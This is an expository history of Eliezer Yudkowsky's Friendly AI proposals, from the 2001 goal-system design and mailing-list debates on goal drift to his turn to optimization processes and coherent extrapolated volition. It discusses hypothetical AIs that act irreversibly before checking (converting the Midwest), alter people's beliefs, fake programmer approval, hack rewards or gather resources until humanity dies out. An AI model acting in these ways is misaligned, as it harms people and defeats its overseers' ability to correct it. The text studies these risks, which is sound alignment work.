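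The AI could also correct its programmers' mistaken beliefs. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road is morally correct to drive on, although both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. A programmer from the left-driving faction might tell an AI that driving on the left is morally correct. If the AI traces this view to a concern for human life and a false belief that the left is safer, it can keep the concern, replace the belief and direct cars to the right.

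When a programmer feels sure of a judgement but cannot fully explain it, the AI records the judgement as an "anchor", a reference to whatever was going on in the programmer's mind at the time. If the programmer's stated argument fails, the AI keeps the judgement for the time being and looks for the missing reason. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to protect every favourite rule this way, because the AI would see that the anchors came from the programmers' nervousness and could dismiss them all at once if it had reason to think the nervousness misplaced.

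Yudkowsky expected the search for reasons to make the AI depend less on any one programmer's personality. People tend to justify themselves by appealing to values their listeners share, so two AIs that learned the reasons of different people should agree more than those people do. The AI's philosophy would ultimately rest on what humans have in common, an idea he developed in 2004 into the extrapolation of humanity's wishes.

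Shapers also help with the problem of the rewired brain. They are causes of the AI's goals, not goals themselves, so changing what a programmer values does not change what is Friendly. But Yudkowsky conceded that if the definition of Friendliness depends partly on what the human species is like, an AI might try to alter people's moral beliefs to make its goals easier to satisfy later.

This layer was difficult to put into practice because it required a very capable AI. Yudkowsky considered philosophy one of the most sophisticated subjects, and would not have been surprised if a young AI's guesses about shapers were useless. He thought they might still be useless when the AI most needed them, which was when it first became able to improve itself very rapidly.

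### Repairing the design itself

The first two layers let the AI correct its idea of Friendliness, but the fault might lie in the goal system that holds the idea. Yudkowsky argued that an AI cannot repair such a fault if it has no way to represent it. Talking to the AI may not help either, because a superintelligence might understand its programmers well enough to predict anything they could say. Their words would then give the AI no new information. He called this point the Bayesian Boundary. Beyond it, the AI would have to respond to the reasons the programmers would have for speaking, whether or not they spoke.

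Causal validity semantics was supposed to let the AI correct its programmers' mistakes. Yudkowsky explained it with an AI that plans to type the word "friendly". It types "f" and "r", and then something outside the plan adds a "q". Unless the AI has a specific reason to think "frqendly" is a better word, it deletes the "q" and carries on, because the letter came from an extraneous cause that interfered between the intention and the result.

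In the 2001 design, the AI should regard its own code as the result of a chain of causes that begins with its programmers' intentions. A typo, a software bug or a bit flipped by radiation can interfere with that chain, and so can a badly designed goal system that does not do what the programmers pictured. The AI should then rewrite itself as they should have written it.

Yudkowsky suggested teaching this in stages, starting with typing errors. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, which shows the AI that what the programmer types can differ from what the programmer means. Next, the programmer makes decisions based on false beliefs and later takes those decisions back. The AI learns to find deeper faults in the programmer's reasoning only after these two stages.

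The design relies on a rule that Yudkowsky called derivative validity, under which nothing can be more valid than whatever caused it. He meant it to protect the AI in a philosophical crisis. If the AI suspects that humans are fundamentally wrong about its purpose, the rule does not free it to choose another. Humans are also the source of everything else in the AI, including its judgement, so the suspicion casts doubt on all of it. If the AI wants a morality from outside humanity, it has to explain where that morality comes from. Yudkowsky did not claim that this argument would persuade every possible mind to follow human purposes.

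In the third dialogue, the AI has this layer. It again decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and he protests. The AI reasons that its goals should follow from what a sane version of him wants, and that if he has changed his mind, he has probably learned something. It agrees to revise its goals and apologises for having already transformed the Midwest while they were talking.

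This AI accepts correction but acts without waiting for it. For the fourth dialogue, Yudkowsky integrated external reference semantics better and added "ethical injunctions", which are rules against acting on reasoning that is more likely to be mistaken than right. He also put the AI through several "wisdom tournaments", exercises in working through situations where it might go wrong. The AI still first thinks it should probably make copies. But it remembers having been wrong before, and it knows that a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it checks with the programmer first.

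Its reasoning amounts to a simple inequality. If *p* is the chance that it has misunderstood, *L* is the harm it would do by acting on the misunderstanding, and *c* is the cost of waiting, it should ask whenever an answer would reveal the mistake and:

p × L > c

When the harm is enormous, even a tiny chance of error is enough reason for caution. But the fourth AI has had several improvements at once, so the dialogue does not show which of them makes it cautious. The AI also still has an absurd idea of love, which the programmer has only begun to correct when the dialogue ends.

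Yudkowsky acknowledged a flaw in the rule of derivative validity. The causes of an AI run back through its programmers, human evolution and the formation of the Earth to the Big Bang. If nothing at the start of that chain was valid, the rule implies that nothing later can be. He argued that a rule that invalidates everything also invalidates itself. He proposed that the AI instead use its whole philosophy to judge each part of that philosophy and the history that produced it, a process he called renormalization. He distinguished this from circular logic, in which a single principle justifies itself, but admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

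A philosophy can pass this test and still be bad, because cruel principles can support one another as well as kind ones can. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would need to start with some correct ideas about Friendliness, but could then reach the right result despite many mistakes by its programmers.

### The 2002 debate over drift

Readers on two mailing lists, Extropians and Yudkowsky's own SL4, doubted that any goal would survive repeated self-modification. In January 2002, Wei Dai predicted that superintelligences would quickly settle on long-term goals that never changed. Dai expected that they would not die and be replaced, as people are, or adopt attractive ideas that turn out not to work. Clements (2002) objected in *Stablity of SIs* that nobody could predict this.

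A month later Zero Powers, the correspondent who had complained about supergoals and subgoals, argued that nobody can impose friendliness on a superior. Human genes, for example, gave people a desire for sex because sex leads to children, but intelligent people learned to have sex without having children. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had told humans what to do "without telling us why", and that people resist it using abilities that also evolved, such as arguing about morality. He concluded that how a system changes matters more in the long run than where it starts, so he wanted the AI to understand the reasons for its goals and to have the same means of revising them that humans have.

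Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, made a more technical objection. He accepted that an AI with Friendliness as its chief goal would try to preserve Friendliness whenever it changed itself. But sooner or later it would almost certainly make a small error that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then plan its next change with this impaired judgement, and the errors could build up.

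Adding a second goal of never changing the concept would not solve this. In a mind like Novamente, each concept gets its meaning from its connections to a huge number of other concepts, so the concept of Friendliness could look the same while everything that gave it meaning changed. Goertzel suspected that only constant contact with friendly humans could keep the concept stable, much as people in a community keep one another's definitions aligned, and he did not think even that was certain to work.

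Goertzel returned to the subject in the spring, comparing goal systems to the weather. Informal arguments about the stability of weather had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. Goertzel expected the serious study of goal stability to begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered on 3 May that weather was the wrong comparison because a mind improving itself makes choices, and anyone who saw only random drift would miss the other forces at work. If an observer could look at a finished Friendly AI and see only a complex system following its dynamics, he wrote, its builders had "screwed up the job completely".

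This describes the AI that Yudkowsky wanted but does not show that the 2001 design would produce it. The disagreement is about whether the AI would repair its errors faster than it made them. If each of 1,000 rewrites has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging the AI's grasp of Friendliness, there is only about a 37% chance that none of them does. This figure matters much less if the AI can detect and undo the damage, but Goertzel argued that the damage might affect the judgement the AI needs to detect it. External reference semantics offers some protection, because a damaged AI would still treat its programmers as better informed and could learn from them that something was wrong. This is close to Goertzel's remedy of human contact, and it works only while humans can tell the AI something it cannot already predict.

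In his reply to Yudkowsky that December, Hibbard observed that his two critics had made opposite objections. Goertzel feared that an AI's values would drift, and Yudkowsky had just complained that the values of Hibbard's machine would freeze. Hibbard did not mind if they froze. He argued that a machine that valued human happiness would refuse any change that threatened that value, just as a sane mother would refuse to modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. He admitted that nobody could prove the value would not drift. Yudkowsky had also asked what would happen if happiness was not what people really wanted, and Hibbard answered that getting what he wanted made him happy.

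Freezing the AI's values would make any mistake permanent, whether the programmers chose the wrong value or put the right one into the machine incorrectly. Yudkowsky's design therefore had to let the AI's description of Friendliness change while the thing it describes stayed the same.

By 2004, Yudkowsky considered it "relatively straightforward", at least in theory, to keep a well-specified goal fixed in a system that modifies itself. He thought it much harder to find a framework for such a goal that would not wipe out humanity. Goertzel was less confident about keeping goals fixed. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), he wrote that he had found new ways to think about goal drift but "certainly didn't answer the question". He was still working on it in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024).

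### What programmers could have built

External reference semantics is the most complete part of the design. Yudkowsky thought programmers could add it to any existing AI that stored its goals as explicit statements. He specified how the AI should represent its uncertainty, how it should update on what the programmers say, and how the uncertainty should affect the value of its plans. A programmer in 2001 could have built a small system like this and tested whether it asked for guidance or faked the programmers' approval.

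Yudkowsky did not specify what makes the AI's hypotheses refer to Friendliness rather than to something else. In his examples, the AI's only link to Friendliness is its estimates of how likely the programmers are to say various things if an action is Friendly and if it is not. If the AI is certain of those estimates, it has the same reason to protect them as it had to protect G3. If it is uncertain about them, it needs some other way to judge what counts as evidence. He deferred this problem to shaper/anchor semantics, and from there to causal validity semantics.

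Yudkowsky only partly specified shaper/anchor semantics. His rule for factual errors is clear enough to test in simple cases, such as a driver who is wrong about which side of the road is safer. But Yudkowsky gave no general method for working out someone's reasons from what they say, and the AI can tell good shapers from bad ones only by using other shapers.

Causal validity semantics mostly describes what the AI should do. Deleting the "q" is easy because the AI knows which word it meant to type. But it has no record of the goal system its programmers meant to build, and they may not have a clear idea of it themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that if the programmers got a "horrible sinking sensation" about the AI, it should understand that something had gone deeply wrong, but he did not explain how to build an AI that would understand this.

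Yudkowsky dated his main conclusion about this layer to April 2001 and called it "very tentative". Yet he considered the layer essential and wanted programmers to install it one stage before the AI could conceive of a philosophical crisis. The design therefore depended most on its least developed part just when the AI was becoming too intelligent for its programmers to correct. In 2004 he wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right on the first try, "not even close". Researchers later studied how to build AI that accepts correction as a subject in its own right.

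## What led Yudkowsky to drop the goal system as his starting point

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an essay published on Overcoming Bias in September 2008, Yudkowsky traced his move away from goal systems as a starting point to when he first understood the idea of an optimization process "in full generality". He wrote that he looked back and thought he had been a fool only after that. He did not mention the gaps in the 2001 design. He also warned that he could hardly bear to reread his old writing, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. His mailing-list posts from 2002 to 2004 provide a check on parts of his account.

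### The 2002 paper and Gilliam's remark

Yudkowsky's move away from the goal system began with *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he announced in draft on 7 April 2002. The paper drew on the work of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, and it made him think about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He came to see the two as opposites, because natural selection has to try out every design in reality, whereas an intelligent mind can imagine a bad design and reject it without building it. He had drawn the same contrast on a mailing list that February, calling evolution "an unintelligent process with no predictive foresight".

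In 2008 Yudkowsky still considered this a major insight, but also a sign of how limited his view had been. He compared his younger self to someone who thinks all fruit is either apples or strawberries.

Yudkowsky believed at the time that he was writing about AI, but much of the paper was about the brain. His theory required each sense to have controllers that produce mental images by working in the opposite direction to its feature detectors. He said that feedback connections in the visual system fit this idea well, but acknowledged that neuroscientists did not yet claim such controllers exist. The day after the announcement, Ben Houston, a cognitive science student, sent comments mostly about neuroscience, such as how fast neurons fire.

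By Yudkowsky's account, a reader named Emil Gilliam then pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked much like his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky had described five levels of organisation in human thinking and had not proposed different ones for an AI. Gilliam asked whether he was keeping too close to the human pattern. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and replied that, even if it was possible in theory, it was probably too difficult for human engineers because they would not understand it while building it.

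An exchange with Goertzel in early May 2002 supports this account, because in it Yudkowsky judged an AI design by how closely it matched the human brain. Goertzel thought a mind could form new concepts by opening up old ones and combining their internal parts. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think humans did this and that an AI should not start off doing it either, though it might be worth trying in an AI that had all the other machinery a mind needs. He also told Goertzel that Novamente had the wrong components and levels of organisation. It represented thoughts as logical statements instead of mental images, and such statements, he wrote, "are not how thought actually works".

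By 2008 he considered his reply to Gilliam an excuse. He wrote that people who really understand something can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, while people who do not understand flight think a flying machine needs feathers. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, another 2008 essay, he placed all humans in a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, and wrote that people who talk about "AIs" are really talking about minds or optimization processes in general.

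A reader of the memoir asked Yudkowsky whether he now thought engineers could create a completely alien mind, and whether he had a feasible design for one. The essay contains no such design. His comparison with flight explains why engineers who understood intelligence would not need to copy humans, but it does not show that anyone understood intelligence that well.

### A third example from fiction

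Yudkowsky wrote that a science fiction story he was trying to write finally broke his attachment to humanlike designs. He never finished the story, and by 2008 he would reveal only its central device, a physical effect that narrowed the range of possible outcomes without thinking or evolving. He compared the effect to his Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies.

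Because it was only a story, he felt free to work out the consequences. If the effect guarantees that C will happen, and C can happen only after B, then B must happen too. If B depends on A, then A must also happen.

Suppose the effect guarantees that a certain ship will be in port on Friday. A storm on Thursday would sink any ship at sea, so this one must have reached shelter by Wednesday night. To do that, it must have set out early on Tuesday. Nobody on board foresaw the storm, though an observer might credit the captain with caution. The reasoning runs backwards from an outcome to its causes, like the chain of subgoals in *Creating Friendly AI*, but it involves no beliefs or desires.

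When Yudkowsky had only human intelligence and natural selection to compare, he thought of them as opposites. His plot device gave him a third case, which was neither a mind that looks ahead nor a population that evolves, so he had to ask what all three had in common. He answered that each one "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called any process that does this an optimization process.

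By September 2002, Yudkowsky had already moved partly away from using the goal system as his starting point. In a mailing-list discussion, Gordon Worley suggested avoiding the word "intelligence" when talking about evolution. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, replied with definitions that covered both intelligence and evolution. He defined "nonaccidental achievement" as development towards a goal state that appears with some regularity across different classes of physical systems. Successful reproduction qualifies because it is the apparent aim of widely different organisms and accounts for much of their complexity, while nothing similar is true of stars. He defined intelligence as what produces nonaccidental achievements by using an internal model of reality.

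These definitions identify a goal state without referring to anyone's wishes. They also show that only five months after the draft appeared, Yudkowsky had a category that covered both evolution and intelligence. But he still attributed their success to a kind of learning. He wrote that such processes work because they imperfectly approximate Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Natural selection fits this description because genes that did well in past environments become more common, much as a reasoner relies more on a hypothesis that has predicted well.

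He also agreed with Worley that every known achievement of this kind had evolution somewhere in its causal history, since evolution produced humans and humans produced technology. The effect in the story required neither evolution nor anything like learning, so Yudkowsky could use it to separate the narrowing of the future from these two features, which all his real examples shared. An invented case can clarify a concept in this way, but it is not evidence that the effect could exist.

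### The argument against the word "goal"

Yudkowsky argued on philosophical grounds that "goal" is a mentalistic word, one that describes things in terms of minds. Electrons have no goals, and when people imagine a goal, they imagine someone who wants something and understand that person through empathy. He noted that many of the 71 definitions of intelligence collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg refer to achieving goals. He wrote that it was only in hindsight that achieving goals seemed to him the same as squeezing the future.

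People who define intelligence as achieving goals can ask whether some goals are better than others, or how much wisdom it takes to judge between them. They can also talk about an AI that realises its goals are not what its programmers meant. Yudkowsky wrote that such remarks "somehow don't translate" when the subject is something like the Outcome Pump.

Yudkowsky's own 2001 book, *Creating Friendly AI*, shows what he was objecting to. It devotes a chapter to the mistake of reading human traits such as selfishness into machines. But Yudkowsky also imagined that if a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, with an entirely different underlying philosophy, a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would redesign itself to match. It would also have enough "strength of philosophical personality" for people to trust its philosophy over that of its programmers.

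An AI steering towards the wrong outcomes will change course only if something in it responds to what its programmers intended. Saying that the AI "realises" what they meant makes this easy to overlook, because a well-meaning person who realised it would usually care.

This is a good reason to distrust the word, but Yudkowsky already knew of it in 2001, when he designed external reference semantics to supply the missing step.

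The argument goes too far if it implies that a physical process cannot revise its own targets. A thermostat could reset itself each night to the average temperature that a house's occupants voted for that day. It might hold the house near 73 degrees on Monday and near 70 on Tuesday. An engineer could describe every step, from counting the votes to changing the setting, without supposing that the thermostat wants anything.

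Human intelligence was also one of the three cases from which Yudkowsky generalised, and humans judge and change their goals all the time. The idea of revising goals doesn't apply to the Outcome Pump because the device has no mechanism for it, but other optimization processes may have one. The argument therefore gives designers a reason to specify how an AI would correct its goals, but no reason to think an AI could not correct them.

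Yudkowsky also moved from this broad idea to a much narrower one. He wrote that he could now see a mind taking in sensory information and sending out instructions to act, with a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes in between. With the right utility function, such a machine would steer the future anywhere. This is the expected utility maximizer of decision theory. Natural selection does not use a model to choose its next step, and the effect in the story does not think at all. The three examples show that things unlike minds can narrow the future, not that an advanced AI would have a utility function at its centre.

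A commenter named Roko raised a similar objection under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Roko denied that every mind is an optimization process of the kind Yudkowsky had described, and saw no evidence that minds become such processes as they modify themselves. As an example, Roko gave a program that endlessly switches its world between the only two possible states. If the program preferred one state, it should stay there. It could be indifferent, but then anything it did would count as maximizing utility.

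Legg replied that the program could be maximizing a utility function that assigns 1 to a history of alternating states and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if utilities can apply to whole histories, then every agent trivially maximizes something. Another commenter pointed out that standard theories do use histories, since even a pleasure takes time. Histories are reasonable to value, but a description that fits every possible agent does not help predict what a particular agent will do.

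In his reply, Yudkowsky agreed that not all minds are good optimizers and said he did not regard humans as expected utility maximizers. He added that some problems in Friendly AI, such as preserving people's self-determination, are hard to express in those terms, but he still stood by the insight.

Legg did not see why the new idea was a big deal, and suggested that this might be because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. The equations had not changed, since the ideal behind the 2001 goal system was already mathematically equivalent to expected utility. Legg's reaction helps explain what Yudkowsky gained from the new idea, which was a way to think about those equations without imagining someone who wants things.

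### The verdict on the 1997 design

Yudkowsky then looked again at the AI he had wanted to build in 1997, which was supposed to discover the meaning of life and act on it. He wrote in 2008 that, until this second look, he had never quite admitted to himself that the design would "definitely" have wiped out humanity for no purpose. He now thought it would have turned everything it could ever reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

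Yudkowsky did not explain why, and a reader complained that he had not connected the new idea to the failure of the old design. The likely explanation starts with the AI not knowing its purpose. Energy and computing power would help with almost any purpose, so the AI could usefully collect them before finding one.

Suppose it thinks the meaning of life is equally likely to be X or Y. If it spends its resources on X now, it has a 50% chance of spending them well. If it waits, let *q* be the probability that it learns the answer. Should it learn nothing, it can still guess. Its chance of spending the resources well is then:

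q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q

If waiting has no downside, it is better to wait whenever *q*, the chance of learning the answer, is above zero. Even a *q* of 1% raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 50.5%. If there is no answer to find, the AI could go on gathering resources and never use them, and human beings would be obstacles or a source of useful material.

Yudkowsky could have reached this conclusion in the terms he used in 2001, by describing an AI with subgoals but no supergoal. Thinking about outcomes made the conclusion easier to see, because he could ask what the universe would end up containing without first imagining what a wise machine would decide.

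Yudkowsky's certainty that the 1997 design would have led to extinction is harder to justify. An AI that did not know what mattered might keep humans alive in case they turned out to matter, or because they could help it find the answer. Whether it did so would depend on details that the design left open. Yudkowsky described the result only "roughly", and only to the extent that the design was coherent enough to discuss. This uncertainty is a good reason to call the design reckless, but it doesn't show that extinction was certain.

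### Dating the change

Yudkowsky wrote that he had missed the flaw in the 1997 design for "six damned years", which puts the change in about 2003. A commenter under the original essay remembered an earlier change, Yudkowsky's decision to design Friendliness into an AI, which he made before he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process. The commenter thought that "this mostly happened about a year earlier" and recalled feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out, in late 2000 or early 2001.

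The two changes also explain an apparent conflict with his 2004 statement that he had acknowledged the problem with his early philosophy at twenty, around 2000. He described his position in 2001 as a gradual retreat, in which he recommended building a Friendly AI to be on the safe side but did not accept that his earlier plan would have been fatal. On this account, he changed the plan around 2000 and fully condemned the old one about three years later.

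The mailing-list posts are consistent with a date of 2003 for the change. In September 2002 Yudkowsky was still defining achievement in terms of a "goal state". In May 2003 he criticised a proposal to train an AI to produce happiness, as judged from people's faces, voices and body language. He objected that vast numbers of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would meet this test. The AI would appear to work properly until it had the power to replace humans with them. He was asking which physical outcomes would meet the test, regardless of what it was meant to achieve. But this objection does not date the change, because he had already imagined galaxies full of satisfied brains in 2001.

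On 4 January 2004, in an argument with Yudkowsky about whether evolution would continue to shape superintelligences, Perry Metzger quoted him as saying that intelligence is "a vastly faster optimization process" than natural selection. By then Yudkowsky was comparing the two as optimization processes. If the change in wording reflects the change in his thinking, it took place between September 2002 and the start of 2004.

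### What was new and what he renamed

Another reader of the 2008 essay asked why Yudkowsky called his awakening "naturalistic", since his previous view had seemed naturalistic too. The question was fair, because *Creating Friendly AI* already described a thermostat as steering a house towards a set of physical states. It also had a passage on the "physicalist perspective", which Yudkowsky warned was dangerous for humans to dwell in. He knew in 2001 that a mind is a physical system, but by 2008 he was recommending this view as the place to begin.

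Yudkowsky's new category, optimization processes, included minds as well as things with no thoughts, no capacity to learn and no evolutionary history. Much of the rest of the change was in terminology, with supergoals becoming utility functions. In 2001 he had started with a mind and asked how its goals should be arranged, but now he started with the outcomes a process produces and asked what could be producing them. He also became much more confident that a superintelligence could pursue a worthless outcome, which affected his estimate of the danger.

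In June 2006 Yudkowsky called his draft chapter on AI and global risk the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and asked people to redirect their links to it from his older book, *Creating Friendly AI*. A participant in the SL4 discussions wrote in a retrospective, *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, that most of the book was very hard to understand and that Yudkowsky later disavowed it.

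Yudkowsky kept one concern from the older work. In June 2002 he wrote that the real problem was to find a strategy that would lead any team's AI to a Friendliness based on people's own wishes, or to something better, whatever the programmers believed at the start. He thought this meant teaching the AI how people argue about morality. Once he pictured the AI as an optimizer that would pursue any utility function it was given, he still had to decide how to get people's wishes into that function.

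## Coherent extrapolated volition as a target for an optimizer

*Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004), posted on the Foresight Institute's website in June, announced a new essay called *Collective Volition*. The essay was about what a "recursively self-improving optimization process" should do if the Singularity Institute managed to get one running. Yudkowsky joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole human species approved. He later renamed the essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

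The essay mixes Yudkowsky's old vocabulary with his new one. He still wrote of a "self-modifying goal system", but warned at the start that his terms were misleading. He said he would keep calling the machine an AI or a superintelligence, although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The essay also addressed a new subject, what a Friendly AI should pursue, which Yudkowsky admitted he had "flinched away" from in his earlier work.

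### The three problems

In the essay, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems:

- keeping a well-specified invariant fixed in a system that modifies itself
- choosing something good for the AI to do
- designing a framework for invariants that does not automatically wipe out humanity

An invariant is a property that stays the same through every change. Here, it is the target the AI keeps however often it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky thought keeping the target fixed was the easiest of these problems in theory and designing the framework was the hardest. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was his answer to what the AI should do, and he compared arguing about what it should do to planning the victory party before the revolution.

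His example of a reward button shows why a fixed target is not enough. Users press the button when the AI pleases them, and the AI's invariant is to maximise the reward. Once it is powerful enough, the AI may fill the solar system with storage for ever-larger numbers that record its total reward. It has kept its target, but the programmers were wrong about what that target meant. Better methods for preserving targets would make the AI pursue this unintended outcome more reliably.

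The problem is harder because people cannot say exactly what they want. In a chat that a mailing-list member quoted on 27 May 2004, Yudkowsky said that humans are not "mathematically well-specified themselves". He suggested making the AI's invariant depend physically on the contents of human minds, so that programmers would not have to list those contents. He also suggested that the AI stop extrapolating when its predictions became too chaotic. CEV therefore also addresses part of the framework problem by specifying where the AI should look for its target, but it does not explain how to write code that makes it do so reliably.

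### From a decision to a volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his decision, and used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

Fred's volition is easy to work out here because he lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky then supposed that Fred was a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, and asked what code Fred would want a Friendly AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he might write different code depending on how those years went. But some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what either is.

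Yudkowsky used the word "dynamic" for the procedure by which the AI infers what people would want from what it knows about them. In CEV, this means inferring what they would want if they knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is, and if they thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.

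The dynamic also takes account of the people we wish we were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. It would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, the dynamic extrapolates what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", because people change one another's minds as they develop.

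In principle, the AI tries to predict what would happen if someone gave each person new knowledge, let them think for a year, or watched their opinions change over fifty years, but it would only approximate this. Yudkowsky worried that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, and that forbidding such simulations might bias the results. He had no solution and said to ask him again in a year.

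### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far the AI could trust an extrapolation, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard the volition would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance the person would readily agree with it, at a medium distance they would agree after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

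Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. It is not a majority vote, and Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60%. He gave no formula, but suppose each person in the larger group has a weight of 0.1 and each person in the smaller group 0.9. For every 100 people, the larger group's preference would have a total weight of 6 and the smaller group's would have 9.

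He also wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80% probability that humanity's distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. This would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake. The AI would need much more agreement to steer humanity into one narrow outcome than to prevent one, because steering closes off the rest of the future while a ban leaves most of it open.

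If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

These rules went out of date in two days, because Yudkowsky realised that he had confused CEV as a first procedure for asking what humanity wants with CEV as a permanent set of rules for what he called a "Nice Place to Live". He now thought that the rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to the second use. If the first procedure required broad agreement for every positive step, replacing that requirement would also need broad agreement, and humanity might never escape a bad rule. He left the correction in to show that he was still working on the theory, and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

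The correction weakens one of the proposal's main safeguards, the preference for "no", which protects people from extrapolations they could not understand. After the correction, this preference belongs in the first procedure only if it does not block improvements. Yudkowsky did not say how the AI should distinguish improvements from changes the safeguard should stop.

### The initial dynamic and the Last Judge

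The initial dynamic is the first procedure the AI runs to find out what humanity wants. Yudkowsky wanted it to be good enough to work out what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution, or something that is not an AI at all. The initial dynamic could then replace itself with that answer, or shut down if people would not want their extrapolated volitions to have any effect. The programmers would not have to get everything right, but they would have to build an initial dynamic that could recognise a better design.

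For this reason Yudkowsky rejected an initial dynamic that gave each person a separate wish. A collective procedure could hand everything over to individuals, but separate individual procedures could not rewrite the rules that governed how they interacted, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He gave the example of a six-month-old, whose mind may contain no wish to grow into a human adult. An AI that extrapolated only that mind might turn the child into something else.

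To choose a fair starting point, Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were writing the first superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. He would not want them to write in their own moral code, so he concluded that he should not write in his. In 2002 he had already wanted a strategy that would work for any team of programmers. He now proposed extrapolating the volition of all humanity and giving the programmers no larger vote than anyone else.

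The initial dynamic might still do something terrible, so Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was unsure whether this was wise. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, including by changes that people now regard as moral progress, and a judge today might veto a good future for similar reasons. He expected the finished theory to determine whether the AI needed such a check.

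He drew a firmer line between stopping the AI and adjusting it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the programmers rejected the first result, he would allow them about three attempts in all, and he thought a team that needed more was incompetent. Choosing among three results would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4.

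### Why ten commandments would miss most of what people value

Many people suggested to Yudkowsky that programmers should give an AI a few good moral principles. To show what was wrong with this, Yudkowsky imagined human values as the sum of many components, one for each psychological drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here *x* is an outcome. Programmers who write ten commandments can at best give the AI V₁ to V₁₀, rough copies of the first ten components, and the AI will have nothing corresponding to U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. It will therefore accept any loss in the missing components in return for the slightest gain in the ones it has.

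Suppose one future scores 9 for safety and 8 for liberty, while another scores 10 for safety and 0 for liberty. People who value both equally prefer the first, by 17 to 10, but an AI with only safety in its utility function prefers the second, by 10 to 9.

The argument does not depend on the exact formula. The number 245 only stands for "hundreds", and Yudkowsky admitted that human psychology is not really based on utility functions. The argument requires only that people care about things the list leaves out and that the AI's choices affect those things. It therefore applies less to an AI that does one small task under supervision, because such an AI has few opportunities to trade liberty for safety.

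Yudkowsky thought real proposals were even worse than the ten components. Their supporters usually wanted to give the AI ten moral statements without the emotions that lead people to interpret such statements sensibly. With CEV, no one would have to write the list, because the AI would work from human minds that already contain all the components.

### The AI as an approximation to humanity's decisions

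Michael Roy Ames, a participant in the SL4 mailing list, described collective volition as data that would help the AI work out what humans want. On 12 June 2004 Yudkowsky replied that it was not data, and that the AI was "an optimization process that defines itself as an approximation to collective volition".

He began with a simplified case in which humans and AIs are both expected utility maximizers. If the AI's goal is to satisfy human utility functions, whatever they happen to be, it can succeed by altering people until they are easy to satisfy. If the programmers instead give the AI the human utility function as its own, altering people gains it nothing, because its goal is now to bring about the outcomes they originally wanted.

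Humans are not expected utility maximizers, so they have no utility function to transfer to an AI. Yudkowsky proposed treating a person as a process that produces decisions, and having the AI approximate what extrapolated humanity would decide. He considered this more general than asking what people would want. For example, people can decide whether to look for the best option or settle for a good enough one, and a utility function does not easily represent that choice. He pointed out that the original mathematics of expected utility also starts with decisions, which it can summarise with a utility function if they obey certain consistency rules. He was not sure how to define his more general version formally.

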